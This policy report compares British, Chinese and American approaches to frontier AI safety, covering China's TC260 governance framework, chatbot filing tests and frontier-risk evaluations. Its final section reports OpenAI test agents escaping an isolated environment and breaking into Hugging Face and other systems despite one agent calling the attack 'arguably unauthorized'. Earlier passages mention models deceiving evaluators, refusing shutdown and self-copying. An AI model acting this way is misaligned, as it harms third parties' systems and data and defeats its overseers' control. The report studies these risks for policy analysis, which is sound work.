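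The clause was not yet law. On 18 November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the UK had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The report lists ten gaps, including the lack of any legal right to access models and of any power to halt a release. The first gap listed is the lack of a definition of which harms are acceptable and how much risk is too much. Three years after Donelan's paper, Parliament had still not set a standard for judging the institute's results.

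### Loss of control reaches the prime minister

The risk that Kyle had left out of his press release then became the government's main message on AI. The institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026), wrote to Burnham on 29 November, and he had their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* published the next day. They believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they "remain highly uncertain". They also judged that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence these techniques will work on much more capable systems, as quoted in the Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

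Their argument concerns AI systems that help build their successors. According to a summary of the evidence in the business magazine Inc. Russia, by August 2026 Claude models were doing most of the work, under human supervision, on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, up from less than 1% in February. The magazine also reports that an average OpenAI researcher was managing agents whose daily output equaled almost six eight-hour working days, up from about half a day at the start of the year.

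The directors thought even partial automation was dangerous. If agents write more code and run more experiments than people can check, a company has to rely on other AI systems to check them, and a mistake those systems miss may affect the next generation of models. Outsiders would learn of this late, because companies now use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some.

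The letter has weaknesses, several of which it acknowledges. Many of the figures are the developers' own estimates. Shortages of computing power or training data could slow progress, as could the models' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. Nobody had yet seen a company develop a new model without people. Still, a government security body told a head of government that it did not know whether existing safety methods would remain effective.

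Burnham's response was closer in language to the Bletchley summit than to Kyle's Munich speech. "Humans must always retain control over AI systems," he told a committee of senior MPs, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He wanted the G20 group of the world's largest economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain chairs it in 2027. He also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, not only to allies as Kyle had.

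National security remained a concern. In the same appearance, Burnham said AI tools had enabled a recent cyberattack on Britain's welfare ministry, and he ordered a review of every department's defenses. But concern about loss of control now had the prime minister's backing, which protects the institute's work on it better than a closing paragraph in a 2025 letter. Concern about bias had no comparable backing. Under Burnham's proposed principles, AI should be "a force for good, not harm", but the principles do not mention discrimination.

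He also gave the institute the new task of drafting international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami. According to Inc. Russia, the institute was preparing voluntary standards for monitoring advanced models, being open about automated research, and managing risk. Developers currently decide how much danger is acceptable in their own products, and a voluntary standard would leave that decision with them.

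## How China's AI Safety Governance Framework defines risk

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". Food safety is *shipin anquan*, and national security is *guojia anquan*. This makes it hard to translate the change British ministers made in 2025, when they signaled a new purpose for their institute by replacing "safety" with "security" in its name.

### One word, two translations

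TC260 used "safety" in the English title of its Framework, while the law firm Haynes Boone used "security" in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*. Both translations are correct, but an English speaker might expect a "safety" framework to deal with accidents and misbehaving models, and a "security" framework to deal with spies and hackers.

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", so translators must choose between them throughout the text. The English version of the first edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), warns that AI-generated content can threaten "the safety of citizens' lives and property, national security, ideological security". The Chinese sentence uses *anquan* for all three. English usage requires "safety" for citizens and "security" for the state, so the translation splits a single concept that the Chinese text applies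 to both citizens' property and the ruling party's ideology.

The Chinese word *anquan* is translated as both "security" and "safety", and sometimes both translations appear in a single title. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a Chinese national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China that took effect in November 2025, is subtitled "Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services".

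The Framework's descriptions of particular risks are therefore a better guide than its title, which doesn't make clear whether its drafters were thinking of the nation or of people everywhere.

### From two classes of risk to three

In version 1.0, TC260 sorted risks into two classes. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, including its data and computing systems. Application risks come from how people use it, and TC260 divided them into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. Version 2.0 adds a third class, derivative risks, for the effects of widespread AI use on society and the environment.

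| Class | Examples in version 1.0 (2024) | Examples in version 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Unexplainable outputs, poisoned training data, backdoors, foreign export restrictions | Hallucinations, meaning false outputs that a model presents as fact |
| Application | Cyberattacks, help with weapons, cognitive warfare, changes to the social order, AI seizing control | Deepfakes, the spread of weapons knowledge |
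| Derivative | No such class | Falling demand for labor, strain on electricity and water, emotional dependence, changes to the social order, AI seizing control |

Published summaries disagree about when the third class of risk was added. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* places it in version 1.0. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes it as new in version 2.0, as does Jiang's (2025) China Daily article, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*.

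SESEC and Jiang are right that version 1.0 sorts risks into two classes. In it, TC260 wrote that it identified risks "from two perspectives: the technology itself and its application". A table of the first version's risks in DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) has the same two classes. Geopolitechs also attributes to version 1.0 concerns about data centers' electricity use and students losing their creativity. Neither is in that version's list of risks, so the Geopolitechs author probably took them from the 2025 list.

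The mistake is easy to make because some of the risks are older than the category that now contains them. TC260 had already listed changes to the social order and AI seizing control as ethical risks in 2024. In 2025 it moved them into the new category, added other risks, and greatly expanded the passage on jobs.

TC260 lists supply chain disruption among AI's inherent risks, warning that "certain countries" might use export restrictions to disrupt the supply of chips, software and tools. This is an odd entry for that class because an embargo is a foreign government's decision rather than a property of AI, though it would still harm a hospital whose diagnostic system needs replacement chips. The framework thus treats as a source of risk the same kind of restrictions that American officials defend as protecting US national security.

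### Whom each passage protects

The AI Safety Governance Framework refers to the state, society and humanity, often within a few lines of each other. The table takes its version 1.0 wording from TC260's English text. For version 2.0, it takes the passage on jobs from Sheehan and Singer and the other three passages from Jiang.

| Subject | Version | Wording | Who or what is protected |
|---|---|---|---|
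| Ideology | 1.0 | AI content can threaten "national security, ideological security" | The state and the ideas it upholds |
| Social stability | 1.0 | Faulty systems threaten "socioeconomic security and stability" | The economy and society, alongside individual users |
| Employment | 2.0 | "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor" | Workers and the existing economic order |
| Social order | 2.0 | "upending conventional views on employment, childbirth, and education" | Established ways of life |
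| Weapons knowledge | 2.0 | "peace and security risks across all regions" | People in every country |
| Loss of control | 2.0 | "risks of vying with humanity for control" | Humanity |

The passage on social order differs most from the American and British mandates because it can apply when nobody has been hurt. Suppose AI companions become so satisfying that a million young adults decide not to marry or have children. Even if those adults were content, TC260's wording would cover the change because it threatens conventional views on childbirth.

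Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework extends concern about weapons to a wider group of people than version 1.0 did. In version 1.0, TC260 described help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a threat to "national security, economic security, and public health security", without specifying whose. Version 2.0 refers to extremists and terrorists who could endanger every region. A Chinese evaluator who followed the newer wording would count deaths from an outbreak abroad as well as those in China.

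The first version's passage on cognitive warfare (the use of false or manipulative content to shape what people believe) also covers interference in the internal affairs "of other countries". Read literally, that would include a Chinese model that helped a Chinese agency spread fake news before a Philippine election. CAISI's political-narrative test addressed a similar risk, but checked only for Chinese Communist Party narratives.

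The opening principles in version 1.0 of TC260's framework call for safeguarding "national sovereignty, security and development interests", protecting the rights of citizens and organizations, and guaranteeing that AI "benefits humanity". The principles do not rank these aims.

Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, again combined the aims in an official commentary on version 2.0, published on the website of the Cyberspace Administration of China. According to Jiang, Wang wrote that the Framework aims to hold the bottom line of national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. An AI system that escaped control could threaten all three, so the aims are compatible in that case.

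Humanity's survival and stability could also conflict. If a laboratory in Shanghai discovered that a popular model disables its own monitoring, publishing the result would serve humanity's survival by helping researchers abroad check their models. It might also frighten the public and embarrass a leading Chinese company, so an official who put stability first would have a reason to keep the result quiet. Wang's formula would support either publishing or withholding it.

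### Keeping AI under human control

Version 2.0 adds a governance principle on trustworthy applications and preventing loss of control. Wang called the shift toward human control a "major leap". Hong Yanqing, a professor of cybersecurity at the Beijing Institute of Technology, explained that the principle requires guarding against runaway risks that could threaten human survival and development.

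TC260 had already warned in 2024 that AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and attempt "to seize control from humans", so Wang went too far in crediting version 2.0 with bringing humanity's survival into the scope of AI safety. But TC260's 2024 measures against ethical risks mostly aimed to prevent discrimination. The closest it came to a remedy for loss of control was to ask for emergency controls on AI in government, critical infrastructure and other sensitive areas.

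The 2025 framework is more specific, with a new appendix on trustworthy AI that begins with human control and states that people should "retain the final decision-making authority", according to Sheehan and Singer. For extreme situations, the framework suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control".

A circuit breaker stops a system automatically when it crosses a limit. For example, a company might let an AI agent rent computers for its research but cut off the agent's access if it rents more than 50 in an hour. One-click control would let an engineer shut the agent down by hand. Both work only on machines that the company controls, so neither would stop a copy that the agent had already made of itself on a server in another country, which is one of the dangers the framework describes.

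Open-weight models are harder to control because anyone can run a copy. Version 2.0 warns that these models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. It proposes better assessment of flaws that spread from one model to another, a remedy Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying. The drafters also want developers to exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from training, but they acknowledge that broad datasets may contain the foundational knowledge.

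"Loss of control" is also an imprecise term in Chinese policy. Tsinghua University's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2025) found no established definition of it for AI in Chinese literature. The Framework uses the phrase for at least two things besides AI escaping human direction, so counting every mention would overestimate how much the drafters wrote about that risk. Version 1.0 mentions loss of control "caused by improper use or external attacks" in fields such as self-driving cars and medical diagnosis, which is closer to an ordinary malfunction. Version 2.0 has a heading on "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons", where the danger is people misusing knowledge they get from a model.

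### How to grade a risk

In version 1.0 of the framework, TC260 sorted risks by type but not by severity. DLA Piper contrasted this with the European Union's AI Act, which has four levels of risk. TC260 did propose a testing system based on risk levels, and a register for AI systems that passed some threshold of computing and reasoning power or served certain industries.

Version 2.0 of the framework has five risk levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. SESEC lists three factors for choosing among them: how intelligent the system is, where people use it, and how widely. Sheehan and Singer describe the method as relatively high-level, and the drafters want each sector's regulator to adapt it.

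The American cyber test could miss the biology model, even though the model helps with work on dangerous viruses. Suppose 300 laboratories use the model and a health regulator scores each factor from 1 to 5. The regulator might give the model 5 for its use in pathogen research, 4 for intelligence and 1 for scale.

The scores average about 3.3, which would make the risk "considerable". If the regulator used the highest score instead, the risk would be "extremely serious". These scores are invented, but any regulator that adapts the method will have to decide how to combine the factors.

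Of the framework's risk factors, scale of use is the most likely to mislead. It helps in judging the risk of emotional dependence, because an app with 40 million users can harm far more people than one with 4,000, but it is a poor guide to pathogen risk, since a single user could start an epidemic. A regulator that averaged the factors would underrate this kind of catastrophe, which the framework describes in more detail.

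### What the Framework is for

No developer has to use this grading method. The Cyberspace Administration's announcement, as translated by Geopolitechs, calls version 2.0 a "technical document" of the standards committee. But the text has more authority than a report by independent experts. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), an article in the official Science and Technology Daily, attributed it simply to "the Chinese government".

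According to Geopolitechs, the Cyberspace Administration has not rushed to write more binding AI laws since its rules on generative AI, and uses the framework's yearly updates to keep its influence. Because the framework is guidance, officials can add a risk one September and see how companies respond before deciding whether to require anything.

The Framework also has a diplomatic purpose. TC260 said it wrote version 1.0 "to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative", a set of principles for all countries, which China announced in October 2023. Version 2.0 also calls for global rules through the United Nations, the G20, the Asia-Pacific forum APEC and the BRICS group of emerging economies.

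### The 2026 version

TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice on the state news agency Xinhua's website (新华网), again links the framework to the Global AI Governance Initiative. This time the drafters included the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology center.

The main change is that AI agents and robots now have their own entries among the application risks, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean analysis of the framework. An appendix explains how to manage an agent from creation to retirement. For example, a hospital that used an agent to buy supplies would give it a unique identity and let it see stock levels but not patient records. A manager would have to approve high-risk actions. When the hospital replaced the agent, staff would cancel its credentials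 and stop any processes still running.

OhmyNews also reports that version 3.0 analyzes real cases in which models deceived evaluators or refused to shut down. This is a considerable improvement on the 2024 warning about self-aware machines, because a laboratory can test whether a model obeys a shutdown command, while nobody has an agreed test for self-awareness.

Version 3.0 still covers risks to the state, including threats to ideological security, cognitive warfare and supply chains disrupted by export controls. OhmyNews calls the supply-chain clause the most striking, though the framework has included a similar warning since 2024. The principles for trustworthy AI now include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. That right would appeal to, say, an Indonesian government that wanted to buy both American and Chinese systems, but it has little to do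 with whether a model is reliable.

OhmyNews oversimplifies when it concludes that Americans see the danger as technology escaping human beings, while Beijing sees it as technology escaping the order of state and society. Its American examples, such as kill switches and a ban on superintelligence, are ideas before Congress, and neither is in CAISI's mandate. The article also acknowledges that version 3.0 of China's framework includes all the catastrophic risks on the American list.

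Officials want companies to do much of the safety checking. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties carry out verification, and regulators conduct reviews and spot checks, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on China National Radio's website. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei of the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology center said China urgently needed regular professional testing to detect poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' guardrails.

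Supporting documents already include China's guidance on agent identity, GB/Z 185-2026 (the "Z" marks the series as advisory). In May 2026, TC260 released ethics and safety guidelines for AI applications, which emphasize human leadership over AI systems. The World Internet Conference (2026) described them as a principles-based reference document. OhmyNews lists the five grading levels among the additions in version 3.0, but SESEC had found them in version 2.0. Version 3.0 pairs them with detailed rules for each industry.

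### Do the drafters mean it?

Foreign analysts disagree about how to interpret the passages on catastrophe. The passages may express real concern among Chinese officials and experts. They may also be written partly for foreign readers, to present China as a responsible power while American companies rush to develop AI.

There is good evidence that Beijing uses the Framework abroad. TC260 published the first two versions with official English translations. On 15 September 2026, the day after version 3.0 came out, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun took questions about American researchers' warnings that AI could kill everyone. He cited the new version and called for safeguards to stop AI "from getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). The timing let him present China as already acting on the danger while Americans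 were still debating it.

At home, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, emphasized other dangers in an article for a Chinese magazine on internet policy, which HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* summarizes. He put political security first, warning that hostile forces could use deepfakes and automated accounts to threaten China's political system and ideology. His other five risks were cyberattacks, leaks of secrets, foreign domination of AI technology, strain on how China governs society, and changes in warfare. He did not list AI escaping human control. But his ministry's job is to catch spies and stop subversion, so his list may reflect its priorities more than those of the whole government.

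Sheehan and Singer nevertheless judge that version 2.0 was mainly for a domestic audience. Officials released it during China's own cybersecurity week, although the UN General Assembly was meeting a week later. At the UN they presented a different initiative, on spreading the use of AI. The first version had also led quickly to Chinese technical standards, which would be unlikely if it had been written only to impress foreigners.

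Chinese specialists also discuss AI catastrophe when writing in Chinese. Weng Chunlu's *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025) proposes rules to prevent an AI "Chernobyl accident" and recommends safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup protections. Weng is a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, which trains Communist Party officials. He doesn't make policy, but since he wrote in Chinese, he was probably not writing for foreign diplomats.

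A Chinese-language report from Tsinghua University, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026), includes a chapter on terrorists using advanced language models. It is weaker evidence because it grew out of discussions in Munich with the Brookings Institution and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, and the foreign participants may have helped choose the subject.

The two audiences are also hard to separate. President Xi Jinping told an international conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI must always remain under human control, according to am730's *習近平世界人工智能大會發表主旨講話 「AI非某國獨奏應全球合作交響」*. He also urged countries to oppose stretching the concept of national security in AI, or placing their own security above that of others. Two months later, the notice for version 3.0 gave Chinese drafters the guiding principle of strengthening awareness of risk and ensuring that AI is safe and controllable, the same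 Chinese phrase that Xi had used in Shanghai, where many of his listeners were foreign.

Sheehan and Singer point out that an AI system beyond human control would also be beyond the Chinese Communist Party's control. A government that tolerates no rival center of power could sincerely fear such a system even if it cared little about people abroad.

The concern therefore looks real but ranks below other goals. Sheehan and Singer find that China still prioritizes developing AI over addressing its risks, and that control of political content has driven most of its binding rules. A legal duty to test models for self-copying, comparable to the existing duties on political content, would be stronger evidence that the concern is sincere than anything Xi or the drafters have written.

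## What Chinese rules require developers to test

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has to assess it and file the results with the government. Most of that assessment concerns what the chatbot says. These requirements come from a set of rules separate from the Framework, which doesn't require any testing.

### Filing a public AI service

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. Providers must go through their local cyberspace office if their service has "public opinion attributes" or social mobilization capabilities, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). These terms roughly cover services that could shape what many people think or get them to act together. The law firm Han Kun,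 in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), finds the same wording in China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which also required a security assessment.

The duty to file therefore depends on a service's influence over the public, not on how capable the model is. The provider of a popular chatbot has to file even if the chatbot is mediocre at chemistry and coding. A company that used a much stronger model only for its own research would not have to file, because it would not be offering a public service.

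Companies with their own service complete a national filing, while those whose apps call a model already on file register locally. By the end of 2025, companies had filed 748 services and registered 435 apps, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The regulator's notices for January to April 2026, which Digital Policy Alert tracks, bring the totals to 868 services and 530 apps.

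Consultants reportedly charge between 15,000 and 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) to handle one filing, according to China Briefing (2026). Regulators also police services after launch. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign, they took action against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information, the law firm Merits & Tree reports in *人工智能月刊* (2026).

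### The standard behind the filing

TC260 set out the assessment in February 2024 in a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). A company could assess itself or hire an outside assessor, and had to submit the report when it filed. If it assessed itself, its legal representative, its head of safety assessment and the person responsible for legal compliance all had to sign the report.

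That document became the basis for a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it. The standard keeps nearly all of the 2024 numbers.

The letters "GB/T" mark a recommended standard, so a company doesn't break the law just by departing from it. But China Briefing explains that regulators often use such standards to judge whether a company has complied with binding laws. The minimum pass rate carries more weight than the other numbers because it is in the main text, while the refusal rates and question-bank sizes are in an appendix "for reference". Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard,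 was unsure how far officials could enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. A company needs a minimum number of test questions for each risk and, for the first two groups, a library of keywords for spotting bad content.

| Group | Risks | Questions per risk | Keywords per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
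| Content that violates "socialist core values" | 8 | 50 | 200 |
| Discriminatory content | 9 | 50 | 100 |
| Commercial violations, such as leaking trade secrets | 5 | 20 | None |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 20 | None |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | 20 | None |

These minimums total 1,130 questions, but the bank must have at least 2,000, so the company decides how to allocate the other 870. It updates the questions monthly and the keywords weekly.

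The company then draws at least 1,000 questions at random and has people read the model's answers. It draws at least 1,000 more and checks those answers with software. In both rounds, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. This rate applies to the model's raw output, before any separate filter removes anything, which may be why the rules allow up to one bad answer in ten.

A second test covers refusals. The company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, then tests the model on at least 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the sampled questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The 5% cap stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses anything sensitive.

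If more than 5% of the material from a website or other source is "illegal and unhealthy", the company cannot use that source for training. Reviewers must also read at least 4,000 items from the training data and find at least 96% of them acceptable. Software must check at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98% of what it checks must pass.

### One chatbot takes the test

A hypothetical company in Chengdu builds a study assistant for university students. Its staff write 2,200 content questions and draw 1,000 of them. They find a listed risk in 83 of the assistant's answers, for a pass rate of 91.7%. Software then checks the answers to a second draw of 1,000 and flags 71, for a pass rate of 92.9%. The assistant passes both rounds.

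It then refuses 289 (96.3%) of the 300 questions it should refuse, which is enough. But it also refuses 21 (7%) of the 300 it should answer, including harmless ones about Chinese history, and the limit is 15. The engineers retrain the model to be less cautious. Wrongful refusals fall to 12, but correct refusals fall to 281, four short of the minimum. After another round of training, the model makes 287 correct refusals and 14 wrongful ones, and the company can file.

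The 90% is an average over all the risks, so an assistant could reach it while handling one risk badly. If 50 of the 2,200 questions were about separatism, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 23 of them. The assistant could answer all 23 badly and lose only 2.3 percentage points. A regulator who read those answers might well object, even if the total still reached 90%.

The same company also writes the questions, draws the sample and marks the answers, unless it hires someone else. Even with honest marking, a model with a true pass rate of 89% would reach the 90% threshold by chance in about one in six random samples of 1,000.

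The assistant might also be able to guide a student through making a nerve agent, but the rules don't require the company to test for this. If an employee added ten questions about it under the heading of terrorism, four or five would probably be sampled, and failing all of them would lower the score by less than half a percentage point. An average is a reasonable measure of rude or inaccurate answers because each does limited damage, but one good answer about nerve agents could be enough to kill people.

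### Counting the risks

Three of the 31 risks are plainly political: inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming national security or the national image, and encouraging separatism or undermining social stability. Five more fall under the same heading of socialist core values: terrorism and extremism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, false and harmful information, and anything else the law prohibits. On a broad reading, eight of the 31 concern politics and social order.

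None of the entries mentions weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. An evaluator could fit some of these harms into the existing entries, since instructions for a bomb might count as promoting terrorism or endangering somebody's health. But the test would still measure whether the model gives a bad answer, not whether it could break into a network or copy itself. The main text includes instructions for companies to look for backdoors and watch for malicious inputs, but these measures protect the model from attackers and don't protect other people from the model.

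In 2024 TC260 told providers to be cautious about AI that could deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to its use for writing malware or making biological and chemical weapons. It set no test questions or pass rate for these risks, so a company could comply by considering them without running any tests. The 2025 standard omits this passage. The drafters may have thought a national standard should contain only things a company can check, or that the Framework, published between the two documents, was a better place for it.

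### Does content security protect the public?

One objection to these tests is that they mainly protect the state's control of speech. Sheehan and Singer's finding that control of political content has driven most of China's binding AI rules supports this objection. The official reply is that content security protects the public. TC260 makes this point in general terms in the preface to *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), describing its approach as people-centered and meant to steer AI toward good ends.

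The list of risks partly supports the reply. Sixteen of the 31 concern discrimination or other people's rights, including their health, privacy and reputation. Under the standard, services suitable for children must also let guardians limit children's use. Such rules benefit individuals, such as a woman whose face appears in a fake advertisement, whatever the government's motives were.

The minimums in the table support the objection, though. A company needs at least 200 keywords for content that harms the national image but none for content that endangers a person's health. It also needs two and a half times as many test questions about the national image as about health. Harm to the national image is also hard to describe as harm to the public, because an accurate answer about a famine or a corrupt official could damage that image while helping the person who asked.

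The cap on wrongful refusals also gives the state more influence than it would have if models refused to discuss politics. The questions a model should answer must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so the model cannot avoid these subjects by refusing. But its answers must also avoid the political risks in the first group. A company therefore has to train its model to discuss the political system in an acceptable way. CAISI's test of Chinese political narratives measured the kind of answer this training could produce.

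### Frontier tests outside the filing system

Chinese researchers test for catastrophic risks on their own initiative. The best-known work comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research body. It wrote a risk management framework with Concordia AI, an independent social enterprise in Beijing, and then applied it to models from several developers.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers seven risks: hacking, biological and chemical threats, manipulation, AI research without human control, deception, self-copying and collusion between AI systems. For each, it considers where a model operates, who or what poses the threat and which abilities make it possible. It then sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. The yellow line is an early warning, and the red line marks a risk the researchers consider intolerable.

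No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Most also stayed below the yellow line for self-copying and deception, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, crossed it.

These results are from July 2025, and the hacking result is now out of date. A year later, Kimi K3 completed UK AISI and CAISI's simulated network attack.

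The laboratory's February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, adds harder hacking scenarios and a test of "mis-evolution", in which an agent drifts into unsafe behavior as it adds to its own memory and tools. For instance, an agent that saved a shortcut for skipping a security check might keep using it in every later job. The update retests only five of the seven risks, and biological and chemical threats are not among them.

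The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance has also produced a frontier-risk benchmark, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), and many of the paper's contributors also work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Concordia has since written the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) with Z.AI, the developer of GLM-5.2, which CAISI had tested. Three of the framework's eight contributors are from Z.AI.

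China's nearest counterpart to CAISI and UK AISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared shortly before the Paris summit in February 2025. It describes itself as "representing China" in dialogue with AI security institutes abroad, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*. Its official standing is somewhat unclear. DigiChina thought the Chinese government had put it forward, whereas *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) credits leading experts with building it. Both could be true if experts designed it and officials then approved it.

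The association is also more a network than a laboratory, as its Chinese name shows. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that the association's address and phone number are at Tsinghua University, and that member organizations such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology do the testing. In July 2026 the association held a closed-door meeting in Shanghai on frontier AI evaluation and standards, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026).

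A company could still file its chatbot after a yellow or even a red result from any of these bodies. Companies also publish few safety results of their own. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* describes a review of nine leading Chinese developers' disclosures by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Of the 857 models they released from 2021 to mid-September 2026, 31 had a published safety result, and only nine had one by the day of launch. No major developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering all three of hacking, biology and loss of control. The Indian Express notes that companies may have tested in private. That is very likely for harmful content, since the filing system requires companies to test for it but not to publish the results. Nothing comparable pushes them to run private tests on pathogens. SemiAnalysis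 gave no American figures, so its count cannot show whether Chinese companies disclose less than American ones.

### What changed in 2026

Several Chinese agencies moved toward stricter testing in 2026, but by early December none had required tests for catastrophic risks. In July the authorities began building a safety benchmark for large models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) mentions two concerns, data leaks and hallucinations.

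Two days later TC260 published a draft standard for grading AI applications. Developers would use it to place their own products on the Framework's five levels, based on how likely a risk is and how much damage it could do. China Briefing reports that when criteria point to different levels, the strictest applies. This is a sensible answer to a question version 2.0 of the Framework had left open, because a pathogen tool with 300 users could no longer get a milder grade just for having few users. But this would be another recommended standard, and it would assign a grade without by itself requiring a test of what the model can do.

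A planned standard on AI agents could go further, because it will be mandatory. The Standardization Administration listed it first among 29 planned compulsory standards on 27 June. The notice, *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026), gives TC260 18 months to complete it, which would mean late December 2027. China Mobile, a state-owned telecom company, is among the drafters. Little more than the title, "General security requirements for artificial intelligence agent application", is public so far. The drafters could require a company to show that its agent obeys a shutdown command, or they could cover only passwords and access rights.

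TC260 has a reason to include the first kind of test. It warns in the preface to version 3.0 of the Framework that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, and that the speed and direction of this improvement could escape human control. The principles that follow, however, call innovation and development the first priority.

Export controls may bring testing for hacking ability sooner. On 16 October the Commerce Ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, many of them in AI, to its export control list, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Exporters had to start registering immediately, before the list was final. The draft would ban the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. To enforce the ban, officials would have to find out what a model can do, and the filing system does not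 collect that information.

Companies responded within weeks. Tencent and Moonshot released models with weaker offensive hacking abilities, and Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest Qwen model, as Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. This probably makes people abroad safer, whatever the ministry's purpose. But the draft restricts only exports, so a criminal in Shenzhen could still attack a hospital in Chengdu or Chicago with a tool that is banned from export.

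## The same harms under the three mandates

The three mandates are easiest to compare when applied to the same harm. Two useful cases are the mid-2026 break-ins by OpenAI's AI agents, one into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company, and the other into an Australian government website. No state or criminal ordered either break-in. Four other harms help compare different parts of the texts: a biological attack abroad, discrimination, the slow effects of AI on jobs and institutions, and a government's own use of AI.

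### Two break-ins that nobody ordered

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 its staff found an intruder in their systems. The intruder turned out to be a group of OpenAI agents taking a test.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains what happened when the company tested how well several models could hack. The agents were supposed to stay on isolated computers, but they reached the internet, communicated without permission and broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this. Some of the test questions may have had no solution, and the agents rarely gave up. One agent wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but the attack continued.

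Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before it knew whose model was responsible. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets, but was still checking whether customers or partners had lost data. OpenAI later added that some agents had copied private test data into a public dataset, and that one had taken over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company.

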